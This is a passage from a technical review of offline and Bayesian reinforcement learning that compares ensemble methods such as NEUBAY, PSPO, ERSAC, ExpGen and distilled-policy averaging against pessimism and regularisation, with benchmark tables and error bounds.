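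Short imagined episodes make the problem worse. Each one ends in a state whose value comes entirely from the critic, and if no episode continues beyond that state, the critic never trains on it. For an imagined episode of $H$ steps, Ni and colleagues bound the critic's error at the start by

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j+\gamma^H\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the critic's error at the final state and the $\delta_j$ are its fitting errors along the way. At $\gamma=0.99$, an episode of 10 steps passes on 90% of $\varepsilon$, and one of 256 steps passes on 8%. If $\varepsilon$ is 100 and every fitting error is 0.1, the bound falls from 91 to 17. If the fitting errors were 1, it would be 100 in both cases. Long episodes therefore help when the error at the end is much larger than the fitting errors, which is likely if the critic has never trained there.

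The bound measures the critic against the policy's value in the learned model, which may itself be wrong. Long episodes make the agent rely less on the critic and more on the model, whose errors build up from step to step. NEUBAY limits these errors in two ways. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network to a fixed size and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Ni and colleagues tested models on 18 combinations of training and test data, and the worst errors exploded in 16 of them without layer normalisation and in none with it.

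The second is the cut-off in step 4. An imagined episode stops when the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. The final state keeps the critic's estimate, whereas MOReL, an earlier pessimistic method, gives a large negative reward there. The cut-off only has to separate severe errors from the rest, so a rough measure of uncertainty can be enough. It fails if all the models are wrong in the same way, as on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, because their disagreement stays low and the episode continues.

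A stricter cut-off works much worse. If the limit is set so that 90% of recorded steps fall below it, and each imagined step has an independent 10% chance of exceeding it, an imagined episode lasts about ten steps. With this limit, the average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic's estimates rose far above the actual returns. With the usual limit, the longest quarter of imagined episodes lasted at least 64 to 512 steps in most tasks.

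Tests with fixed length limits confirm that both parts of the design matter. On one Walker2d dataset, NEUBAY scored 106.4 with its normal cut-off, 60.2 with a fixed limit of 256 steps per imagined episode, and 4.5 with a limit of 10. The smallest AntMaze maze was an exception, as the strict cut-off raised the score there from 66.1 to 86.0.

### Benchmark results

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. NeoRL has tasks like D4RL's, but its data come from more predictable policies and therefore cover fewer situations. In Adroit, a simulated robot handles a pen, a door or a hammer. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best pessimistic method that also learns environment models:

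| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

On the 11 D4RL datasets with scores for both, NEUBAY averages 82.5 and APE-V 72.7.

NEUBAY's average is lower than the best pessimistic method's on every benchmark, but its results depend strongly on the data. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, such as random ones, and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, such as the training history of an improving agent. It ranked among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage, which often come from a single policy.

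This fits the bandit only in part. Its untried arm is an extreme case of narrow coverage, and the Bayesian agent does well because one pull is an easy and clear test. A walking robot can't test an unfamiliar movement so easily, and models trained on a narrow set of movements may all mispredict the result.

In AntMaze, NEUBAY scored 0.0 and 0.5 on the two large-maze datasets. The reward comes only at the goal, so the agent learns nothing from an imagined episode that doesn't reach it, and the contacts of the robot's legs with the ground and walls are hard to predict. Ni and colleagues found that the robot often stayed near its starting point or ran into nearby walls. Ghasemipour and colleagues' independent value networks, with a penalty, scored above 70 on both large mazes, so environment models aren't always better ensemble members.

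The rankings are also somewhat generous. "Among the best" includes any method whose average isn't significantly below the highest, and NEUBAY's scores often varied widely over its six runs, which makes a real shortfall harder to detect. It had the highest average on 7 datasets, but its lead was statistically significant on only 3. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. The methods they compare with were also tuned this way, but a user with only offline data couldn't run those tests.

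### Adding a penalty and removing the memory

Ni and colleagues ran two further tests to separate the parts of the Bayesian approach. In the first, they restored a penalty by subtracting $\lambda$ times the models' disagreement from each imagined reward, scaled so that a step with average disagreement loses exactly $\lambda$. In the second, they replaced the policy and critic with memoryless ones. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze leave out datasets where NEUBAY scored about zero.

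| Benchmark | NEUBAY | $\lambda=0.04$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

No single penalty clearly improves the average on any benchmark, and strong penalties do a lot of harm. But the right penalty helps a lot on some datasets. On Hopper with medium data, $\lambda=0.2$ raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Choosing the best of the five settings for each D4RL dataset would give an average of 86.8, above VIPO's 83.6. Nearly all of that gain comes from two Hopper datasets, and choosing the settings this way again requires tests in the true environment. The comparison also slightly favours NEUBAY, because Ni and colleagues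 had tuned the other settings for training without a penalty.

Removing memory from the policy helps show whether it adapts. On D4RL, this lowers the average score by 4.3 points, but the whole drop comes from one dataset, Hopper with medium-replay data, where the score falls from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other 11 datasets, the memoryless version averages about 1 point more, and it also does better on NeoRL. NEUBAY's success in locomotion therefore seems to come mostly from learning in long imagined episodes without a penalty, and very little from working out at test time which model is right.

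Ni and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty in these tasks is mild, and that a single observation often reveals which model the agent is in. A memoryless policy can then behave almost like an adaptive one. In AntMaze, much more is uncertain given the data, including the layout of the maze, so the agent has to collect evidence over many steps. Without memory, the agent's average fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

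NEUBAY still includes some forms of caution. It computes targets using the lower of two value estimates, a common safeguard in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on a high proportion of recorded data also keeps the policy from relying too much on the models. Ni and colleagues use the term "explicit conservatism" only for pessimism that a designer deliberately adds to offline learning.

### Drawing a new model at every step

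*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses no uncertainty penalty, but its method, PSPO, trains a memoryless policy, which cannot adapt. PSPO has ten models and draws a new one at every imagined step. The paper notes that PSPO's objective matches the Bayes-optimal one if the model stays fixed for the episode, or if the posterior has only one model left. In the two-switch game, PSPO's policy could do no better than stay.

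During training, PSPO gives more weight to models that agree with the critic. Each model $T$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta F(T)}$, where $F(T)$ is the average squared difference between the critic's estimate and the target that $T$ implies. For example, if $\beta=1$ and two models have $F$ values of 0.5 and 2, their weights are 82% and 18%. These weights don't depend directly on how well each model predicts recorded outcomes. A model that shares the critic's mistakes can gain weight, and the critic then learns from that model. In the HalfCheetah tasks, the weights were so uneven that the ten models counted as only one or two, compared with between three and eight in Hopper.

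To keep the policy from exploiting errors in the models, PSPO pulls it towards the policy that collected the data. For a fixed set of weights, the best policy under this rule is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto \mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $\mu$ is the data-collecting policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. In the bandit, $\mu$ never chooses arm 1, so PSPO's policy never would either. Lin and colleagues call the method free of pessimism, but here it would act exactly like an agent with a heavy uncertainty penalty.

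PSPO nevertheless averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. On the 12 datasets that NEUBAY also used, PSPO averaged 84.0 and NEUBAY 80.1, and the difference comes from Hopper with medium data. On that dataset, making the weights equal lowered PSPO's score by 68%, and removing the pull lowered it by 13%.

PSPO's models consistently predicted higher returns than the policies achieved. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that the method isn't too pessimistic, since real performance still improved steadily. But a user deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy could see the same gap as a problem, because the policy performs worse than predicted.

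### The case for pessimism

One of pessimism's main attractions is that its predictions err on the low side. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) says that in offline Bayesian learning, a policy's expected return under its models should not exceed its true return. An operator with such an estimate can reject a policy before it does any damage. A Bayesian average can exceed the true return even if the posterior is correct.

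PhyB's value estimate falls between the ensemble's average and its worst case. At each step, PhyB takes the $k$ models that predict the least valuable next states and weights each in proportion to $e^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is the value of the predicted state. For values of 10, 8 and 4 with $\lambda=2$, the weights are 4%, 11% and 84%, and the combined value is 4.7, compared with a plain average of 7.3 and a minimum of 4. Even if the ensemble is certain to include the true environment, the proof guarantees only that the predicted return exceeds the true one by at most $\lambda\gamma\ln k/(1-\gamma)$ on average.

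A second argument is theoretical. When data cover only some situations, an agent can have a guarantee that holds in every environment compatible with the data only if it avoids what the data don't support. Ni and colleagues accept this and aim instead for good average performance over those environments. For unfamiliar actions, however, the posterior that weights this average depends largely on how the networks were set up.

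Pessimism also doesn't have to be as crude as the penalised bandit agent. The algorithm in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ERSAC, uses an ensemble of value networks and a memoryless policy. One version summarises the networks' estimates by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and rates a policy $\pi$ in a given state by

$$\pi^\top\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi},$$

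where $\Upsilon$ sets the degree of caution. The penalty depends on how uncertain the policy's overall value is, so it keeps the link between actions that SAC-N loses.

ERSAC improved on SAC-N most when data were scarce. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 recorded steps and ERSAC scored 97. With 100,000 steps, SAC-N scored 98 and ERSAC scored 104. Leaving the most extreme tenth of the value estimates outside the uncertainty set also tended to help, probably because a single bad network could otherwise make the agent too cautious.

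ERSAC's results in RiverSwim, another small task, show that pessimistic learning can do well with data from a poor policy. The policy that collected the data scored 5 on a scale where the optimum is 100. ERSAC scored 60 with the smallest dataset and 100 with the largest. The collecting policy took a random action 10% of the time, so the data contained some evidence about better actions. The pessimistic agent failed in the bandit task because its data contained no evidence about arm 1. Missing actions in a dataset are therefore a stronger argument against pessimism than poor behaviour.

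Pessimistic methods can use long imagined episodes too. Ni and colleagues point to ADM-v2, a method from the same year that imagines whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and does well with an uncertainty penalty. In its tests, long episodes helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak. This result supports NEUBAY's cut-off, but it also means a designer can get the benefits of long episodes without giving up pessimism.

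The choice depends partly on what happens after deployment. In their 2026 position paper, Ni and colleagues accept conservative learning for a policy that has to perform immediately and will never change. If the agent can go on learning, they argue, excessive caution can forgo later gains, because an action given almost no probability may be hard to recover even when later experience would show that it is good. They add that an adaptive policy can still be averse to risk. In the bandit, for example, trying arm 1 ten times lowers the expected total by at most 5 of the 50 points that arm 0 earns, a loss that even a cautious designer might accept. Ten trials would be reckless if one bad pull could destroy a robot. Ni and colleagues recommend restoring the penalty in safety-critical uses of NEUBAY.

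## When regularisation, more varied data or plain averaging is enough

Training an ensemble multiplies the work of training, so a designer has good reason to try methods that need less computation first. Regularisation discourages overfitting in a single network without estimating the agent's uncertainty. More varied training data reduce that uncertainty. If a designer does train several networks, averaging them may be enough, since this cancels random errors without treating each network as a guess about the environment.

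### When an entropy bonus gives the right randomness

The best memoryless policy in the guessing game was random, so one might hope that PPO's entropy bonus produces the right randomness by itself.

In one special case it does. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, action $k$ pays $r_k$, and the bonus has weight $\lambda$. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_k \pi_k r_k - \lambda \sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k .$$

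When the probabilities must sum to 1, the solution is $\pi_k \propto e^{r_k/\lambda}$. The best memoryless guesser uses $\pi_k \propto \sqrt{p_k}$, so the two policies are identical when $p_k \propto e^{2r_k/\lambda}$. Ghosh and colleagues give this result for $\lambda = 1$, following Eysenbach and Levine, and note that it extends to reaching an unknown goal state if the rewards can change over time.

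For the clothing image with label probabilities of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%, the reward for "t-shirt" would have to be $0.69\lambda$ higher than the rewards for "coat" and "pullover", which would in turn have to be $0.69\lambda$ higher than the reward for "shirt". But these rewards belong to an invented one-step task, and a designer would have to know the posterior to set them correctly.

In the guessing game, the agent learns the correct label of every training image. With ten labels, no discounting and a bonus at every guess, its chance of guessing a training image wrong is $9e^{-1/\lambda}$. That is 6% at $\lambda = 0.2$ and practically zero at $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight that Zisselman and colleagues list for their PPO agents. The wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other nine labels, so the agent is as likely to call a t-shirt a boot as a pullover. The policy's randomness therefore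 depends on the penalty for a wrong guess and not on how ambiguous the image is.

### A tree that needs randomness in only one place

Ghosh and colleagues built a task in which a memoryless agent should act randomly in one state and deterministically in all the others it visits. The agent walks down a binary tree, turning left or right at each of $n$ levels. The goal is the leftmost leaf in one of two equally likely environments and the rightmost leaf in the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while reaching any other leaf returns the agent to the root.

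The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the top and then keeps turning the same way. It needs no memory for this, because its position shows which half of the tree it is in. Half of its attempts succeed. If the agent also turns the wrong way with probability $\beta$ at each of the lower levels, its chance of success per attempt is

$$\tfrac12(1-\beta)^{n-1}.$$

The table applies their formulas at $\gamma = 0.99$:

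| Policy | Success per attempt, depth 10 | Return, depth 10 | Return, depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at the top, then no errors | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Coin toss, then 1% errors | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Coin toss, then 10% errors | 0.19 | 0.65 | below 0.0001 |
| Always left | 1 or 0 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Random at every level | 0.001 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

At depth 10, a constant 1% of randomness does almost no harm. Even with 10% errors, the agent gets a higher return than one that always turns left, because it can try again. At depth 100, always turning left beats a policy with 1% errors. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy must have at least some fixed amount of entropy in every state, a deep enough tree removes almost all of its advantage over random play.

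The theorem doesn't describe what an entropy bonus usually does, because a bonus sets no minimum on how random the policy is. Suppose the agent has memorised that the goal in one training tree is on the left. At depth 10, turning left at the top earns a return of 0.90 and turning right earns 0.82, because a wasted trip takes ten steps. If we ignore later bonuses, an entropy weight of 0.01 gives odds of $e^{0.086/0.01}$, or about 5,700 to 1, in favour of left. The odds at the lower levels are similar.

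In practice, the entropy bonus is therefore likely to fail in the opposite way. Its effect fades wherever the training returns differ sharply, including at the top of the tree, where an agent that might have misjudged the side should stay random. It leaves the most randomness where the choice made little difference in training. The PPO agents that Ghosh and colleagues compared with LEEP had an entropy bonus but still generalised poorly on Maze.

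### A guarantee about the gap

Theory does support regularisation in a different sense. In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) consider an agent that trains on $N$ problem instances and then faces a new one. They show that regularisation makes the optimal policy stable, meaning roughly that the policy changes little when one training instance changes.

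Stability limits overfitting. If training is stable, replacing one of 200 training levels with a fresh one and training again hardly changes the policy. The policy's return in any one level is therefore about the same whether or not that level was in the training set, so the average return in training levels must be close to the average return in new ones.

A one-step choice between two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1, shows where the stability comes from. An unregularised agent picks the action with the higher average reward over its 200 levels. Changing one level moves the difference between the two averages by at most 0.01. If the averages are 0.500 and 0.501, that can reverse the agent's choice completely. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the same change moves the probability of either action by at most 0.025.

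The standard proofs of stability rely on strong convexity, which the return of a policy in an MDP lacks. Tamar and colleagues use a weaker property called quadratic growth. As a policy $\pi$ moves away from the best regularised policy $\pi_\lambda$, its regularised return $J_\lambda$ must fall at least in proportion to the squared distance:

$$J_\lambda(\pi_\lambda) - J_\lambda(\pi) \ge c\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\lambda\rVert^2 .$$

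They derive it from recent results on how fast mirror descent, an optimisation method, converges in regularised MDPs.

The guarantee requires the training instances to be sampled from the same prior as the test instance, so it does not cover a robot that trains only in zoos with the otters in the northern half. It also applies to the optimal regularised policy, which training may not find. Finally, it is a "probably approximately correct" result, so the gap is small with high probability but not in every case.

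LEEP's scores on StarPilot showed that a small gap between training and test scores doesn't make a policy good. In the one-step example, if one action really is better by 0.05, the regularised agent chooses it only 62% of the time. A policy that ignores its training is perfectly stable. The theorem is therefore compatible with the tree, where a policy with constant randomness can do equally badly in training and at test.

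### Adding noise during training

Besides reducing overfitting, some regularisers can make the training task itself uncertain. Suppose a designer smudges the robot zookeeper's training maps at random, so that the robot misreads 10% of them even after long training. Following the map now succeeds in 90% of training zoos and peeking in 95%, so ordinary training teaches the robot to peek. In new zoos it finds the otters 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a robot that follows the map.

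In the opening section, a robot that knew which maps to trust reached 97%. The smudges therefore provide 15 of the 17 percentage points the robot could gain, with a single network and no posterior. But the result depends on how much noise is added. If the smudges cause only 3% of misreadings, following the map still looks better in training, and the robot stays at 80% in new zoos. The designer can choose the amount of noise by testing on zoos held out from training.

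Dropout, which PACT uses to measure uncertainty, can have a similar effect if it is active while the agent acts and learns. Ghosh and colleagues point out that noise in the state, the actions or the layers of a network makes the task partially observable, and suggest that this may explain why methods that add such noise often generalise well. But the uncertainty that noise creates need not match the agent's real uncertainty. In the robot example, smudges affect familiar and unfamiliar maps alike, so the robot learns to peek everywhere.

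### Where invariance beats ensembles

Data augmentation and invariance methods remove one cause of failure, a network's reactions to details that don't matter. UCB-DrAC alters the training images and teaches the agent to respond to them as it did to the originals. IDAAC trains the policy separately from the value estimates and adds a loss that discourages the policy from using irrelevant features, such as those that reveal the order of the screens in an episode.

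Zisselman and colleagues compared these methods with ExpGen on Procgen. All agents trained on 200 levels, and these are the scores on new ones:

| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | IDAAC | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
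| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

IDAAC scored higher than ExpGen in 12 of the 16 games, using one network instead of eleven. The difference was largest on BigFish and Plunder. In BigFish, the colours of the fish vary between levels but don't affect what the player should do, so an agent that ignores them loses nothing and has fewer ways to go wrong. PPG, another single-agent method, which trains the policy and the value estimates separately, had the highest score on StarPilot, 47.2 against ExpGen's 31.0.

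Both UCB-DrAC and IDAAC beat LEEP in 14 of the 16 games, all except Maze and Heist, although LEEP's members had probably trained too little. On Maze, UCB-DrAC scores 6.3, close to LEEP's 6.6. For an unfamiliar game, it makes sense to try data augmentation before LEEP.

Invariance helps much less in a maze. Wall positions differ between levels, but they also determine the correct route, so an agent can't ignore them. On Maze, IDAAC and PPO both score 5.6 on new levels, but IDAAC scores only 6.4 on training levels, compared with PPO's 9.1. IDAAC therefore reduces the generalisation gap from 3.5 points to 0.8 without solving any more new mazes. On Heist, IDAAC scores 3.5 on new levels, the score that Procgen's normalisation treats as trivial.

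The two approaches combine well because they address different failures. Zisselman and colleagues replaced ExpGen's ten PPO members with ten IDAAC agents and kept the exploring policy. The combination scored higher than IDAAC alone in ten games, the same in two and lower in four, by at most 0.4 points. The clearest gains were on Heist and Maze, where it kept most of ExpGen's advantage. Across all the games, they estimate a probability of about 0.6 that the combination beats IDAAC, where 0.5 would mean no difference. On a game like BigFish, where the two score the same, the ten extra training runs would not have improved the score.

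Ensemble methods and regularisation overlap. In mutual distillation, several policies learn to imitate one another. *Representation Convergence* (2025) describes this as a form of regularisation and reports that it makes policies less sensitive to irrelevant features of images. LEEP's penalty also makes its members imitate a shared policy, so part of its benefit could come from invariance to such features, whatever its members represent.

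### Why a memory can make memorising easier

A single recurrent network seems to be the simplest way to get an adaptive policy, since it needs no ensemble. It carries a memory from step to step, so it can record which doors were locked or which label was wrong, but what it uses that memory for depends on how it is trained.

This goes wrong for Zisselman and colleagues' agent, which memorised routes through 128 mazes with invisible walls. The agent sees only its own position, so it has to move to learn about the maze. Since $128 = 2^7$, seven well-chosen yes-or-no observations, such as whether a move hit a wall, are enough to identify the maze. After that, the fastest way to the goal is a memorised route.

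This behaviour is adaptive, and it may be close to Bayes-optimal for an agent that is certain it is in one of those 128 mazes. The mistake is in the posterior implied by the training set, which gives every other maze zero probability. In a new maze, the agent eventually finds walls that rule out all 128 candidates, and it has no useful behaviour left.

The effect also appears when the maze is visible. On the standard Maze game with 200 training levels, adding memory to PPO raised the training score from 9.1 to 9.5 and lowered the test score from 5.6 to 5.4. The drop is within the margin of error, but the test score shows no benefit. In separate tests with 200 levels, memory made generalisation worse on Maze and Jumper and had no clear effect on Miner.

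Memory helps only if the agent is still uncertain during training, in a way that resembles its uncertainty at test. ExpGen's exploring policy meets this condition because, in every maze, its reward depends on where it has already been. NEUBAY gets the uncertainty from its hundred learned models. A designer can also create it by producing so many environments that a network can't memorise them. Ghosh and colleagues mention a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube among the successes of recurrent policies. Its designers trained it in simulators with constantly changing physics. One recurrent network may be enough if the simulator can be varied like this, but probably not if there is only a fixed set of 200 levels.

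### Averaging copies of one policy

An ensemble can also improve generalisation when its networks don't represent different environments. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) use policy distillation, training several new networks (the students) to reproduce the outputs of one trained agent (the teacher) on a fixed set of states. The students differ only in their random seeds, and the final policy is the average of their outputs.

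Averaging the students' outputs can help because it reduces random error. In a state that the training data don't cover, a student's output is partly an extrapolation that all the students share and partly a random term left over from its starting weights. If the random terms are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 10 students reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06 and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02, but neither changes the shared extrapolation.

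Weltevrede and colleagues turn this into a theorem for tasks with a symmetry. Their example is a two-jointed robot arm that has to reach a goal in the plane. If one rotates the whole scene around the goal, the correct joint movements don't change. The student trains with the arm's shoulder in a few evenly spaced positions around the goal, and at test the shoulder can be anywhere on the circle. With $N$ students, the shortfall from the optimal return satisfies, with high probability,

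$$J^* - J \le \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\big)}\left(\kappa\,C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The constants $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ limit how quickly the rewards, the next states and the student's actions can change from one situation to a nearby one. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the network and the data. $\kappa$ is the largest distance from any possible rotation to the nearest one in training. For two, four and eight evenly spaced training rotations, it is 1.41, 0.77 and 0.39.

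Adding students shrinks only the second term, so averaging can make up for a gap in the data only up to a point. Training on more positions shrinks $\kappa$.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The optimal policy treats rotated states identically, and the training set contains every training state in each of the training rotations.
- The teacher is optimal in the training environments. It may be arbitrarily bad everywhere else.
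- The students are infinitely wide networks that each output a single number.
- $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this means that the limit on how far two nearby states can drift apart is about 1% per step.

The last condition rules out most mazes, where a small difference in position can put the agent on the other side of a wall.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested the prediction with ordinary finite networks and a hand-written teacher. The table gives average returns over 20 seeds. In the training positions, the return was 1.16 or 1.17 in every case.

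| Training positions | Students averaged | Return in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Averaging 100 students closes about half the gap between training and test, while training one student on twice as many positions closes about 85% of it. The improvement from averaging also doesn't follow the $1/\sqrt N$ in the bound. By that formula, most of the benefit should come from the first ten students, but the return rises more between 10 and 100 students than it does up to 10. The bound only limits how bad the result can be, so the return need not improve at the same rate. The return may improve sharply only once the arm's movements are accurate enough to hit the target.

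They then tried Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms, where the positions of the doorways, the agent and the goal vary and no obvious symmetry links the layouts. The teacher was a PPO agent trained on 200 layouts. Its return was 0.92 in those layouts and 0.74 in new ones. Averaging ten students did better than using a single student for all three datasets. In one comparison, averaging raised the return in new layouts from 0.72 to 0.84, which was also higher than the teacher's.

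This gain is hard to explain as an approximation to a Bayes-optimal policy. Every student learned from the same teacher on the same states, so none of them represents a different environment. At test time, the averaged policy has no memory and always takes its most probable action, so it doesn't explore or adapt, even when the students disagree. Averaging helps because the policy misjudges fewer states, but if it returns to a state it misjudged, it will make the same mistake again.

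In Bayesian terms, the average of many wide networks can fairly be described as a good estimate under a certain prior. But the policy uses only the average and discards the spread, which an agent would need to know when to hedge. If six of ten student networks output "left" for a new zoo map and four output "right", the average sends the robot left. The robot doesn't peek first, because the students learned from a teacher that never peeked.

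Given this result, the unpenalised ensemble in Ghosh and colleagues' ablations may have beaten PPO partly because mixing several networks reduces the effect of each one's errors.

Training students and averaging them is also much faster than training several agents. In Four Rooms, the teacher took about two hours to train and each student about ten minutes, so ten students took less time than the teacher. The students can share a dataset that needs few new environment steps. A designer who already has one good agent could therefore try this first.

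### More varied states or more environments

The same experiments show that performance depends on which states the students learn from. In a harder version of the arm task, the arm's starting pose varied as well as its shoulder position. A single student trained on four scenes had a return of 0.39 in new ones. Weltevrede and colleagues then added twelve more starting poses at the same four shoulder positions. Copying each of the original poses to the other positions, as the theory recommends, raised the return to 0.48. Choosing the twelve poses at random raised it to 0.49, so the improvement seems to have come from the added variety rather than the exact symmetry.

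The teacher's answers on the extra data were good, because this version's teacher had trained on the full range of scenes. Even so, four shoulder positions left a lot undetermined, and the students' return in new scenes was less than half of their return in training scenes.

In Four Rooms, the first dataset contained the states the teacher visits in normal play. For the second, an exploring policy moved the agent for up to 50 steps before the teacher took over, so the teacher's routes began in many more places. The third mixed the teacher's normal states with states from the exploring policy. Both of the more varied datasets gave significantly better results in new layouts than the first. Ten students trained on the second dataset generalised significantly better than the teacher, using about 12% more environment steps than the teacher's training.

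Variety in the states helps only if the student learns the right action in each. In distillation, the student copies what the teacher would do in a state, however the agent got there, whereas in behaviour cloning it copies the action the recorded agent took. With the mixed dataset, half of those actions came from an exploration policy that never tries to reach the goal, and the cloned students did considerably worse. A designer who collects exploratory data should therefore have the teacher relabel it.

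New environments usually help more than new states from old ones. In Ghosh and colleagues' offline mazes, going from 200 to 1,000 training mazes helped far more than adapting with APE-V did. A designer with a level generator can easily produce those 800 extra mazes, but one with recordings from ten buildings can add only more trips through the same ten. Those trips may improve the robot's behaviour in less familiar corners of these buildings, but they don't show how an eleventh building differs.

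## Choosing the ensemble size and testing what caused a gain

A designer who still wants an ensemble after trying simpler methods has to decide how many networks to train and then test what they contributed. An ensemble often changes the amount of data and computation as well as how the agent acts, so a higher score could come from any of these changes.

### What each method costs

The table counts networks and environment steps. The first three rows use the Procgen settings of Zisselman and colleagues.

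| Method | Networks in training | Environment steps | Networks running at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 25 million | 1 |
| LEEP | 4 | 25 million, shared | 4 |
| ExpGen | 11 | 275 million | up to 11 |
| NEUBAY | 100 models, a policy and its critics | none | 1 |

NEUBAY learns from recorded data and uses its large ensemble of models only to train the policy, so the ensemble adds no computation at test time. LEEP, by contrast, has to run all four of its policies on every screen.

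Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP for 50 million steps per game, which took about five hours on a machine with four GPUs, or 20 GPU-hours. On one HalfCheetah dataset, Ni and colleagues needed 6 hours and 10.7 GB of memory per seed to train NEUBAY's models, then 4.4 hours and 2.6 GB to train the policy. They reuse the models for every policy setting they try, so testing ten settings would take 44 hours of policy training and only 6 hours of model training. A smaller ensemble would therefore save little time.

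Sharing weights can make a very large ensemble practical to train. In the D4RL version of APE-V, each ensemble member takes the minimum over a different number of value networks, from 2 to 20 for Walker2d and from 2 to 500 for Hopper. Giving each member its own networks would require $2+3+\dots+20=209$ networks for Walker2d and over 125,000 for Hopper. Ghosh and colleagues (2022) train only 20 and 500 networks, each with a separate output for every member. However, members that share layers are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

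### Full or divided training budgets

LEEP splits one agent's step budget among four members, while each of ExpGen's ten members appears to get a full budget. Zisselman and colleagues don't state ExpGen's total, but they list 25 million steps as the setting for their agents and acknowledge that the ensemble needs more steps than competing methods.

Dividing the training budget among the members makes sense if every step wears out a robot, but it can leave them undertrained, as it did with LEEP in several Procgen games. Giving each member the full budget avoids this, but any gain might then come from the extra training, since a single agent might also have improved with 275 million steps.

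Zisselman and colleagues argue that more training would not have helped a single agent. They trained IDAAC, their strongest single-agent rival, for 100 million steps on Maze and Jumper, and its test score peaked at around 25 million steps, then stagnated or fell. This is good evidence for those two games, although 100 million steps is still far below 275 million. More training did help a single agent in some other games. Going from 25 to 50 million steps raised PPO's test score from 2.2 to 3.7 on Dodgeball and from 7.8 to 8.8 on Miner. Zisselman and colleagues also write that they designed the experiments so that no method would be undertrained, but LEEP's training score on BossFight was below the trivial level.

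One version of ExpGen is a more direct test of whether the extra training steps caused the gain. It takes random actions when its members disagree, so it needs no exploring policy, but its ten members still use 250 million steps. On Maze it scored 6.2, compared with 8.2 for full ExpGen and 5.6 for PPO. The extra steps therefore probably explain little more than 0.6 of the 2.6 points by which ExpGen beats PPO.

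### How many members are enough

The right number depends partly on how rare a possibility the ensemble has to represent. If a possibility has posterior probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples include it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Whether the robot zookeeper should peek depends on a risk with probability $p=5\%$. If ensemble members were independent samples, the chance that at least one of them represented this risk would be 23% with five members, 64% with 20 and 99% with 100. Real members are not independent, so the actual chance is lower.

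Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY with these three sizes. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze leave out the datasets where it scored about zero.

| Benchmark | 100 models | 20 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

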